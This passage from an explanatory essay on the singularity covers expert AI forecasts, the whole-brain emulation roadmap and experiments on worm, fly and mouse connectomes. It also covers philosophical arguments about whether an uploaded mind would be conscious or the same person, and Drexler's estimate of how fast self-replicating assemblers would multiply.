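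The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are also conditional. Its median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, a 50 percent chance that this happens by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050. AI Impacts' dates assume instead that science continues without disruption.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The AI Impacts sample may lean the other way, because researchers at the leading companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Only about 10 percent of the people invited in 2024 replied. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*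 (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems but also have more to gain from optimism.

Quiggin subtitled his October 2026 article "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", a joke about dates that keep receding. The joke fits the older forecasts fairly well, since Good looked about 35 years ahead, and Kurzweil in 1999 and Joy in 2000 both looked about 30. It does not fit the AI Impacts surveys, where the median researcher in 2016 expected high-level machine intelligence in 45 years, and the median researcher at the end of 2024 expected it in 18. Most of the change came after 2022, and all of it was in the same direction, which suggests that earlier respondents underestimated how fast the field would move. Not every group of experts started out with late dates, since *Future Progress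 in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already reported a median of 2040 to 2050.

Surveys give better evidence when they ask about something near and measurable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80 percent of the time on METR's software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The groups also forecast the length of the longest tasks on which any system would reach 80 percent by the end of 2026, and all three medians were between three and four hours. METR measures the result, so these forecasts can be checked independently.

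### Claims that it has already begun

Some people now place the singularity in the present. Fair Observer reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted in January 2026 that "2026 is the year of Singularity". According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he had earlier expected AI to be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

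Musk's claim has a date but no checkable event, so how to test it depends on which singularity he means. If he means an intelligence explosion, each AI system should produce a larger improvement than the last from the same resources. If he means accelerating change in general, economic growth should rise well above its usual range and keep rising. If he means Vinge's prediction horizon, informed people should be getting worse at forecasting even a few months ahead. The forecasts for METR's tasks at the end of 2026 are a small test of this. One bad miss would prove little, but errors that grew each year among experts would give Musk's claim some support.

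## Whole-brain emulation and the experiments behind it

A whole-brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Emulation is the most developed plan for uploading and one possible route to human-level machine intelligence. Its supporters agree with Allen and Greaves that an anatomical diagram is not enough, so they also want to measure how each part behaves. They don't think anyone has to understand how the parts together produce a mind. Researchers can try the plan on small animals first, so more experiments are relevant to it than to most ideas about the singularity.

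### The procedure

The standard plan for whole-brain emulation is the roadmap in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a system's behaviour, from a simulation, which may reproduce only the behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember as much of the event as the writer did.

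The procedure would destroy the original brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue's fine structure with chemicals, then cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An electron microscope would photograph every section. Software would then correct distortions, fill in damaged patches and follow each neuron's branches from one section to the next. The result would be a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

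The software would also have to work out each neuron's cell type and how strongly each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, affects the next cell. A computer would use these estimates in equations that update the state of every neuron from moment to moment, while exchanging signals with a simulated body in a simulated environment. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an environment convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations a second, a tiny fraction of what simulating the brain would need.

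The plan assumes scale separation, which means that the larger parts of a system behave in ways that don't depend on the details of the smallest ones. Physicists can predict how a laser behaves without following its individual atoms, but they can't do the same for turbulence in a fluid. The plan works only if the brain is like the laser, so that a model can ignore everything below a certain size.

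Sandberg and Bostrom list several degrees of success, from an inventory of the brain's parts to an emulation that resembles one individual's brain more than any other. They leave aside whether such an emulation would be conscious or the same person. They also suggest testing the whole procedure by training an animal, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation still has the trained response.

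### How much detail, and how much computing

The table shows what each of the roadmap's eleven levels of detail would need to run a human brain in real time. The last column compares this with LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that TOP500 (2026) ranked as the world's fastest in June, at about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second.

| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Memory | LineShines needed |
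|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functional modules, as in classic AI | No estimate | No estimate | – |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | No estimate | 30 megabytes | – |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 terabytes | 0.0005 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes | 0.5 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 10 petabytes | 4,500 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 exabyte | 4.5 million |
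| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10 exabytes | 45 million |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 100 exabytes | 450 million |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are | 10³⁰ | 1 zettabyte | 450 billion |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 310,000 zettabytes | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 11 | Quantum states | Unknown | Unknown | – |

Most people at the workshop expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Today's best machine looks sufficient for level 4, but level 6 looks out of reach for a long time, so the level required matters more than any forecast about chips.

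The level 4 figure also seems to be ten times too low. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections, ten calculations per connection at each update, and a thousand updates a second, which gives 10¹⁹ calculations a second. That is about four and a half times as fast as LineShine, or roughly half the combined speed of all 500 machines on the November 2026 list, which is 19.57 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

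The most powerful collections of chips are now in AI data centres, which are mostly not on that list. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the two largest sites have the combined computing power of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at 16-bit precision, so the two sites reach about a fifth of what level 5 needs. All 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks would together exceed the level 5 requirement by about half. But these are peak speeds at much lower precision than LineShine's, and the comparison holds only if every chip works on the same brain.

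Zanichelli and colleagues think the main hardware obstacles to emulating mammal brains are now memory and the links between chips, rather than speed. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which one new graphics chip can supply, but also one to two terabytes of memory, which would fill four to seven such chips. Chips that simulate one brain together have to exchange signals constantly.

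The roadmap also estimates when a million dollars would buy enough computing speed for each level of emulation. For level 4, the date is 2019 if prices followed the trend in supercomputers and 2042 if they followed the trend in ordinary computers. For level 5, the dates are 2033 and 2068. The optimistic dates already look wrong. Supercomputer power had been growing tenfold every 3.9 years, which would have made the top machine of 2026 about 40,000 times as fast as Roadrunner, the leader in 2008. The actual top machine, LineShine, is about 1,300 times as fast as Roadrunner.

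### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, so computing power is no obstacle to emulating it. John White and his colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after fifteen years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough for the task, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from nerves to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which pass electrical signals directly from cell to cell. The map combined parts of five worms.

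Forty years later nobody has emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started around 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm gets no sensory feedback from its movements. The project also lacked measurements for most of the channels that carry electric current in and out of the cells, so it used values from other species. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, includes feedback from the body and surroundings, and moves in a realistic zigzag. Real worms also learn which smells go with food, search for food in stages when it disappears, and sleep.

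Modellers lack data on the living worm. Its neurons are hard to record because they are tiny, and they move and change shape as the worm wriggles. One of the largest sets of recordings, by Atanas and colleagues in 2023, covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely moving worms, for about a thousand minutes in total, at fewer than two images a second. No one has yet recorded 90 percent of the neurons at once in this or any other animal.

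Simeon and colleagues tried to model worms' neural activity without using the wiring between neurons. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the neurons' activity for up to about 20 seconds. This is a simulation rather than an emulation, because the networks learn patterns in the activity but not what causes them.

An experiment by Randi and colleagues in 2023 suggests that even a perfect wiring map, or connectome, would mislead modellers. They used optogenetics to switch on neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the paths expected from the wiring. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with, and a connectome does not show these routes.

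### What a wiring map leaves out

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells well but reveal little about their molecules. A connectome therefore doesn't directly give the strength of a synapse, which depends partly on the number and type of receptors there. Even if each of the worm's 5,000 chemical synapses could only be weak, medium or strong, the same wiring would fit 3^5,000 different nervous systems, a number with more than two thousand digits.

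The map also omits chemical modulation. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can change how neurons behave for seconds to hours, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. A map made at one moment doesn't show how synapses change with experience either. An emulation without rules for those changes could not learn, although it might remember its past.

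Researchers are trying to recover this information in several ways. Some estimate a synapse's strength from its size, as Cook and colleagues did for the worm in 2019 by counting the consecutive sections each synapse crossed. Others use expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that light microscopes can see details about 20 nanometres across. Unlike electron microscopy, it can also label particular proteins, including those that determine how a synapse works.

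Another approach is to record an animal's neurons before slicing its brain, and then adjust the model until it produces the same activity. Many models often fit passive recordings equally well, so experimenters also need to stimulate neurons and see what changes. But recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain may be physically impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can hope to measure both, and apply the lessons to larger brains. This could work if mammals' neurons follow similar rules. A method that succeeds in flies would still need testing on mammals, and researchers could check only a smaller share of a larger brain.

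### The fly

The fruit fly shows how much researchers can predict from wiring with crude guesses about the rest. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model of the entire brain from very simple neurons. The voltage V of each neuron, measured from its resting value, follows an equation of this form:

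τ dV/dt = −V + input

The input pushes the voltage V up or down, and between inputs V leaks back towards zero at a rate set by τ. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, resets, and sends a signal to every neuron it connects to. The strength of each signal depends on the number of synapses between the two cells. Whether the signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depends on the sending neuron's chemical transmitter, which other software had predicted from the microscope images.

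When the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would activate the motor neurons, and experiments on living flies confirmed this. The model also did well on a circuit for grooming the antennae.

These successes are good evidence that wiring determines much of what a fly does by instinct. They provide little evidence about memory, because all healthy flies feed and groom in much the same way. The model's synapses also never change, so it cannot learn.

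### The fly that somebody said had been uploaded

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* describes the fly walking around a sandpit in search of banana and sometimes stopping to groom itself, while dots in the shape of a fly's brain flicker beside it. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said that its emulation had over 125,000 neurons, about 90 percent of the fly's total. Within days Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, reports that millions of people saw the posts.

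Eon Systems' own description was more modest. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, published on 10 March 2026, calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and credits the FlyWire connectome and other groups' brain models.

The main criticism concerns the walking. The Transmitter reports that Eon had joined the brain model to an existing virtual body, NeuroMechFly, and trained the combination to walk using reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga pointed out that a random network might walk just as well after such training. Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to rule this out. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

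*The digital sphinx* takes the objection further by linking a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and training the interface between them to reproduce walking. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for using six of them. If training can make a virtual fly walk with a worm's brain, then walking is not evidence that the brain model is right.

A fair test would shuffle the connections, repeat the training and compare the two flies. If the shuffled fly walked as well as the original, the real wiring would have contributed nothing to the walk. A test of uploading would have to show more, such as that the model retained a memory one particular fly had acquired before its death. Eon's demonstration did show that a model of most of a fly's brain can run in a loop with a virtual body, which is one of the steps in the roadmap.

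### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammalian brains. The MICrONS project published its map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex in 2025. The sample holds about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly's brain, and about 523 million synapses, roughly ten times as many as the fly's. The scientists had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, which makes the sample unusually useful for learning how structure relates to function.

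Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the worm cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. The table uses the $100 figure for every animal.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing synapses | Cost at $100 a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Whole nervous system | $30,000 |
| Fruit fly | 139,000 | Whole brain | $14 million |
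| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2 percent of the brain | $7 billion |
| Human | About 86 billion | Less than 0.0001 percent of the brain | $8.6 trillion |

The human figure is probably too low, since human neurons are far larger than those of a young fish and take longer to trace. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's and, based on the roadmap's figure of 10¹⁵ connections, about 20 million times as many synapses.

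The images would also take up a lot of storage. The cubic millimetre of mouse brain produced about 1.6 petabytes of data, and a human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At that rate, imaging a whole human brain would produce about 1.9 million petabytes, or about 2 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes.

Storage may be less of a problem than this suggests. The best compression methods have shrunk such images by a factor of up to 128, which would bring 2 zettabytes down to about 15 exabytes, or 15 million one-terabyte drives. The project could also delete the images of each block of tissue once software has traced the neurons in it. A level 5 emulation takes up only 10 petabytes, about 200,000 times less than the uncompressed images.

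Accurate tracing is harder. Thin branches are easy to lose between sections, and one wrong join can attach part of a neuron to another neuron, so people have to check the software's tracing. In the largest human sample, about a cubic millimetre, they had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. Newer software makes about a tenth as many errors on some measures, and Zanichelli and colleagues think this makes it affordable to check a cubic millimetre completely, though a human brain is more than a million times larger.

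### Whether preserved structure holds memories

Emulating a particular person would require their memories to survive in the fixed tissue, where all activity has stopped. Some evidence suggests that long-term memories could. *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity ceases. The patients wake up with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact. Worms have also kept learned behaviour after freezing and revival, although *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that nobody has independently repeated the experiment. These cases show that memories don't depend on continuous activity, but because the patients and the worms had living cells to restart, they don't show that anyone could read memories from a dead brain.

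*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70 percent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in its pattern of connections and the strengths of its synapses. But only 46 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced methods could read a specific memory from a static snapshot of the whole brain, even one that included the molecules, and 32 percent disagreed. Many thought that reading a memory would also require recordings of the brain's activity or knowledge of the animal's experiences.

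The researchers then asked about a brain in ideal condition after aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically before cooling it for storage. The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that it would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so few were close to the median. Respondents who had published on the physical basis of memory gave a median of 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

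Respondents' median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain could yield an emulation with the original animal's memories was 40 percent, or 62 percent if scientists had recorded that animal's neurons beforehand. The 40 percent is oddly close to the 41 percent for decoding a few memories, a much easier task. In the emulation question, scientists could use recordings from other animals of the same species, which may partly explain this, but many respondents may have been answering from a general feeling about the whole idea. In their comments, some called their answers wild speculation.

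The median respondent expected the first emulation of a worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and gave a 10 percent chance of a human emulation by 2075. Only about 7 percent of the main group and 12 percent of the memory specialists replied. But the invitation did not mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to take part.

Extrapolating from past maps gives similar dates. From the worm in 1986 to the fly in 2024, the number of neurons in the largest complete brain map rose 460-fold in 38 years. The same rate would reach the mouse in about 2063 and the human brain in about 2107. However, two points make a very weak trend, and an emulation can lag behind its map by decades, as the worm's has. These neuroscientists expect somebody to emulate a worm in 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the singularity.

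### An economy of emulations

Hanson has studied what would happen if emulations arrived before other machines of human ability, most fully in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. Because software is cheap to copy, he argues, employers would keep adding workers as long as a job paid more than the cost of the hardware to run another one, until wages fell to about that cost. Employers would copy the most productive people, so he expects most emulations to descend from a few hundred individuals. Many would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, and the economy might double every month or so. Extra output would again produce extra workers, restoring the link that, in Davidson's terms, the demographic transition broke. Ordinary people could no longer earn a living by working, but Hanson thinks those who owned shares or property could become rich very quickly.

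## Whether an uploaded mind would be the same person

Kurzweil hopes that uploading will make people nearly immortal. This is one of the largest benefits that people would give up under relinquishment. They would get it only if the emulation was conscious and was the same person who was scanned. An emulation could be conscious and still be somebody else, like an identical twin.

No experiment can settle either question. A successful emulation would remember the original's life and would claim to be conscious and to be the same person, whether or not these claims were true, because its makers built it to behave as the original did. Philosophers therefore rely on thought experiments, which can show that two beliefs conflict or that a theory has consequences few people would accept. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, compares his own thought experiments to Schrödinger's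 cat, which does not prove any interpretation of quantum mechanics right but which every interpretation has to account for.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who stays awake. The surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain, writes a program that imitates it, and connects the program to the rest of the brain. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program. Once the patient is satisfied that they feel the same, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and, Moravec believed, the patient's mind is running on a computer. Later versions of the story replace one neuron at a time.

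The button is a weaker test than it seems, because if the program sends the same signals as the tissue did, the patient will report no difference, whatever has happened to their experience. Chalmers concedes that the result is known in advance and would not be proof, though he thinks people would find it hard to dispute.

His fading qualia argument uses gradual replacement to show that consciousness does not depend on what a brain is made of. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) It goes as follows:

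1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a brain, in which each chip does exactly what one neuron did, would not be conscious.
2. Surgeons could turn the brain into this copy one neuron at a time. The person would behave in the same way at every stage, because each chip sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces.
3. The person is conscious at the start and not at the end, so consciousness must either vanish suddenly or fade.
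4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, can switch off all experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
5. If it fades, somebody halfway through has faint experiences without knowing it. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is watching a basketball game. Joe sees pale pink and hears a distant rumble, but he sincerely describes bright red shirts and complains about the noise. He reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
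6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon copy is probably conscious.

Consciousness also fades when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it, while Joe keeps his. Some blind patients insist that they can see, which looks more like Joe's case. Chalmers answers that these patients, unlike Joe, have damaged reasoning.

The fifth step is the easiest to resist. Anyone who doubts a silicon robot's claim to be conscious also has reason to doubt the same claim from someone whose brain is half silicon. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen offers a different objection in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. He assumes that consciousness has a vague boundary and depends on brain activity as a whole. On these assumptions, consciousness might pass from present to borderline to absent without any stage at which a person definitely has faint experiences.

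The dancing qualia argument is meant to rule out the possibility that a conscious silicon copy would see blue where the original saw red. Suppose that the copy does see blue, and that the brain is replaced a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so replacing at least one of the tenths must make a noticeable difference. If a silicon version of that tenth were installed beside the original, with a switch between them, flipping the switch would change the colour the subject sees when looking at an apple. But the subject would never notice, even while staring at the apple, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals as before.

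Chalmers finds this harder to believe than the story of Joe. He adds that if it were possible, it might already be happening to everyone, because the molecules in a brain change all the time. The argument allows for differences too small to notice. It also leaves open whether running a mind much faster, as in Hanson's economy of emulations, would change its experiences, though Chalmers thinks it would be odd if speed alone did.

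### Searle on simulation

The best-known argument on the other side is that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it. By following the rules, he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program does nothing more, so it doesn't understand the story either.

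Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

Other critics suggested a program that copies the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons, which is close to an emulation. The lecture notes *Objections and Responses* quote Searle's answer that such a program "won't have simulated what matters about the brain, namely its causal properties". He pointed out that a simulated fire does not burn anything down. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as one and thinks another machine with the same causal powers could think too.

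Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but notes that a simulated computer is a computer. Wetness depends on what something is made of, while being a computer depends only on how its parts affect one another. The fire example therefore doesn't show which kind of property consciousness is. The replacement arguments are supposed to show that consciousness, like being a computer, depends only on how the parts affect one another.

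Gradual replacement also leads back to Searle's Chinese room. Suppose that a tiny person takes over the job of each neuron, and that fewer and fewer people then share the work, keeping written records, until one person does it all. If consciousness survives every step, the room contains a conscious mind besides that of the person handling the records. Chalmers accepts this, but others may take it as a reason to distrust his argument.

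In Searle's version of the replacement story, the patient realises that they are going blind as the chips go in. They try to say so, but hear their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this alarm. The remaining neurons behave exactly as they would if the patient could see, and Searle does not think the chips have thoughts of their own.

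To defend uploading, Chalmers has to reject Searle's premise that running a program is never enough for a mind. Searle has to either deny that any chip can do everything a neuron does or reject one of three premises: that consciousness cannot vanish when a single neuron is replaced, that a rational person cannot be badly wrong about their own experience, or that a person's beliefs depend on what is going on in their brain. Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle leaves open whether the laws of nature let only neurons and similar cells support the organisation consciousness needs. If they do, the principle would be true but would not help anyone hoping to upload.

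Replacing neurons with chips also differs from simulating a brain in software. In the replacement story, a separate physical part does the work of each neuron, while an ordinary computer stores the neurons' states as numbers and its processors update them in turn. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects within the hardware. Under this theory, a brain rebuilt from chips could be conscious even if a program imitating the same brain was not.

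### The duplicate

Chalmers distinguishes three main kinds of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians slice up the brain, record its structure and build an emulation from that record. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and replace them one at a time. Non-destructive uploading would copy a living brain and leave it intact, but no technology expected soon could do this in enough detail.

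Non-destructive uploading raises the hardest problem for anyone who hopes to survive being uploaded. Suppose a scanner copies Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is still Dave, so DigiDave must be somebody else. But DigiDave would have been exactly the same if the scan had killed Dave, and it is hard to see how Dave's death could turn DigiDave into him.

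The argument's first premise is that DigiDave is not Dave if the original survives the scan. The second is that if DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original either. Anyone who thinks a person survives destructive uploading has to reject one of these premises.

Closest-continuer theories are incompatible with the second premise. On these theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, so DigiDave is Dave only if there is no BioDave. Whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on events that have nothing to do with DigiDave. If the scan left Dave in a coma, for example, it might depend on whether a nurse in another building kept his body alive.

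Rejecting the first premise means saying that BioDave and DigiDave are both Dave. They would then have to be the same person, even if one was in Paris and the other in Tokyo. The philosopher David Lewis avoided this contradiction in cases of division by saying that two people had shared a body all along, until they separated. This is consistent, but it means that the number of people in a room can depend on what happens to them later.

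Gradual uploading supports the view that an uploaded mind would be the same person. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers imagines replacing 1 percent of Dave's brain each month. Dave doesn't seem to die in any one month, so he presumably survives all hundred. If surgeons did the same work in a hundred minutes, and then in a hundred seconds, the procedure would look much like destructive uploading. Dave should survive this faster procedure too if he survives the slow one.

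These two arguments cannot both be sound. Some philosophers accept gradual uploading but reject the destructive kind, because gradual replacement keeps a single mind working throughout. They then have to say how fast surgeons can replace the brain, or how large a piece they can replace at once, and still preserve the person. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person would survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

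### Patterns, and what matters

Kurzweil's hopes depend on the view that a person is a pattern. In *Who am I — What am I*, Kurzweil (2020) says that the body replaces its molecules within weeks and keeps only their organisation, much as a stream keeps its shape while the water flows past the rocks. This is somewhat overstated, since the DNA in most neurons lasts a lifetime, but the body does replace much of its matter.

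Kurzweil sees the problem with the pattern view. If somebody copied him in his sleep and told him in the morning that his old body was no longer needed, he would object. The copy is therefore not him, and copying him and destroying the original would kill him. He thinks gradual replacement amounts to the same thing, so it would kill him too. But people also undergo gradual replacement in ordinary life, and he leaves the puzzle unsolved. The argument's weakest step is treating gradual replacement as equivalent to copying and destroying, an equivalence that supporters of gradual uploading deny.

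The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks the duplicate case defeats the simple pattern view. If having Dave's pattern is enough to be Dave, then every copy is Dave, even though the copies are different people. Requiring a person to also follow a continuous path through space would rule out the extra copies, but it would rule out uploading too, because only information travels from the brain to the computer. Schneider and Joseph Corabi are pessimistic about gradual destructive uploading because they think it raises the same problems.

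Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. If only one of them had lived, most people would say that Parfit had survived. He cannot be identical to both, but it would be strange to say that he died because both transplants worked. Parfit concluded that he would lose his identity without losing anything worth caring about. He thought the important thing was for someone in the future to have the right psychological links to him, such as memories, intentions and character, whatever caused those links.

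On Parfit's account, nobody has to explain how destroying Dave could turn DigiDave into him. DigiDave has the same links to Dave whether or not Dave is destroyed, and these links are what make survival worth having. The account also implies, less comfortably, that if BioDave learned after the scan that he was about to die, he should find DigiDave's existence nearly as good as living on. Parfit accepted this, though he admitted that part of him would go on doubting it.

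In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker reaches a similar position by distinguishing types from tokens. Two printed copies of a novel are different tokens of the same type. Walker thinks uploading loses the token, meaning the particular individual, but saves the type, and that saving the type may be worth the loss. His view would suit someone who wants their character and projects to continue, but not someone who simply fears dying.

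### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked academic philosophers whether replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death, and about a thousand answered.

| Case | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter rebuilds the body from new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

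The figures include people who only leaned towards an answer. Both cases raise the duplicate problem, so the higher figure for death by uploading may reflect doubts about whether an emulation would be conscious, although the two questions had partly different respondents. About 44 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity, far more than thought a person would survive uploading, so many people who held that view were apparently unwilling to apply it to a computer.

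Only 23 percent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and the uploading question did not specify whether the replacement was gradual. The results are evidence only of what philosophers believe about uploading.

### Whether the survivor would stay human

A person might survive uploading but no longer be human. Joy doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would be "ourselves or even human", and he expected that a robot's existence would not be like a human one in any sense that people understand. Hillis said he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Joy gave little argument for his doubt. An emulation with a realistic simulated body might at first live much as the person did before uploading, so Joy's doubt applies better to what the emulation could later become.

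Vinge argued that a mind would have to grow to live forever, because one that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. But a mind that kept growing would eventually become so much greater that he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with its original self. He also expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, which might make it unclear how many people there were.

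Parfit's distinction between direct psychological links and chains of such links makes this worry more precise. Suppose a mind replaces a random tenth of its memories and traits every decade. After a century it keeps about 35 percent of the originals, and after a thousand years about 0.003 percent. An unbroken chain still links the later mind to the earlier one, but the two share almost no memories or traits. The same would be true of a person whose body never aged, so this is an objection to very long lives rather than to uploading.

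## Self-replicating machines and engineered organisms

Joy's case against genetics, nanotechnology and robotics depends on the claims that their products could copy themselves and that an individual or a small group could build them with knowledge alone. Organisms already reproduce, but it is doubtful that knowledge alone is enough to engineer them. It is also doubtful that machines could copy themselves.

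Nobody has yet built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials, though carbon and other common elements would supply most of what it needs. The idea is much older than Joy's essay. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson assumed that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines in the next century.

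### A copy every thousand seconds

The best-known calculation of how fast an assembler could build things from molecules comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer Eric Drexler. His assembler is a box containing a robot arm a hundred atoms long. A tape carries the instructions, conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm presses them into place. Short arms can swing faster than long ones, and this one would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm. Drexler therefore thought a million placements a second was a reasonable goal, which is about the rate at which the fastest enzymes process molecules.

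To copy itself, the machine would also need extra arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer. Drexler estimated that the whole system would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. Working at a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes to divide.

Because the copies also make copies, the population doubles 36 times in ten hours and reaches 2^36, or about 69 billion, whereas the original machine alone would make only 36 copies. The table continues the doubling calculation, assuming that each machine weighs as much as a billion carbon atoms.

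| Time | Doublings | Machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 29 hours | 106 | 8 × 10³¹ | 1.6 trillion tonnes |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | More than the Earth |

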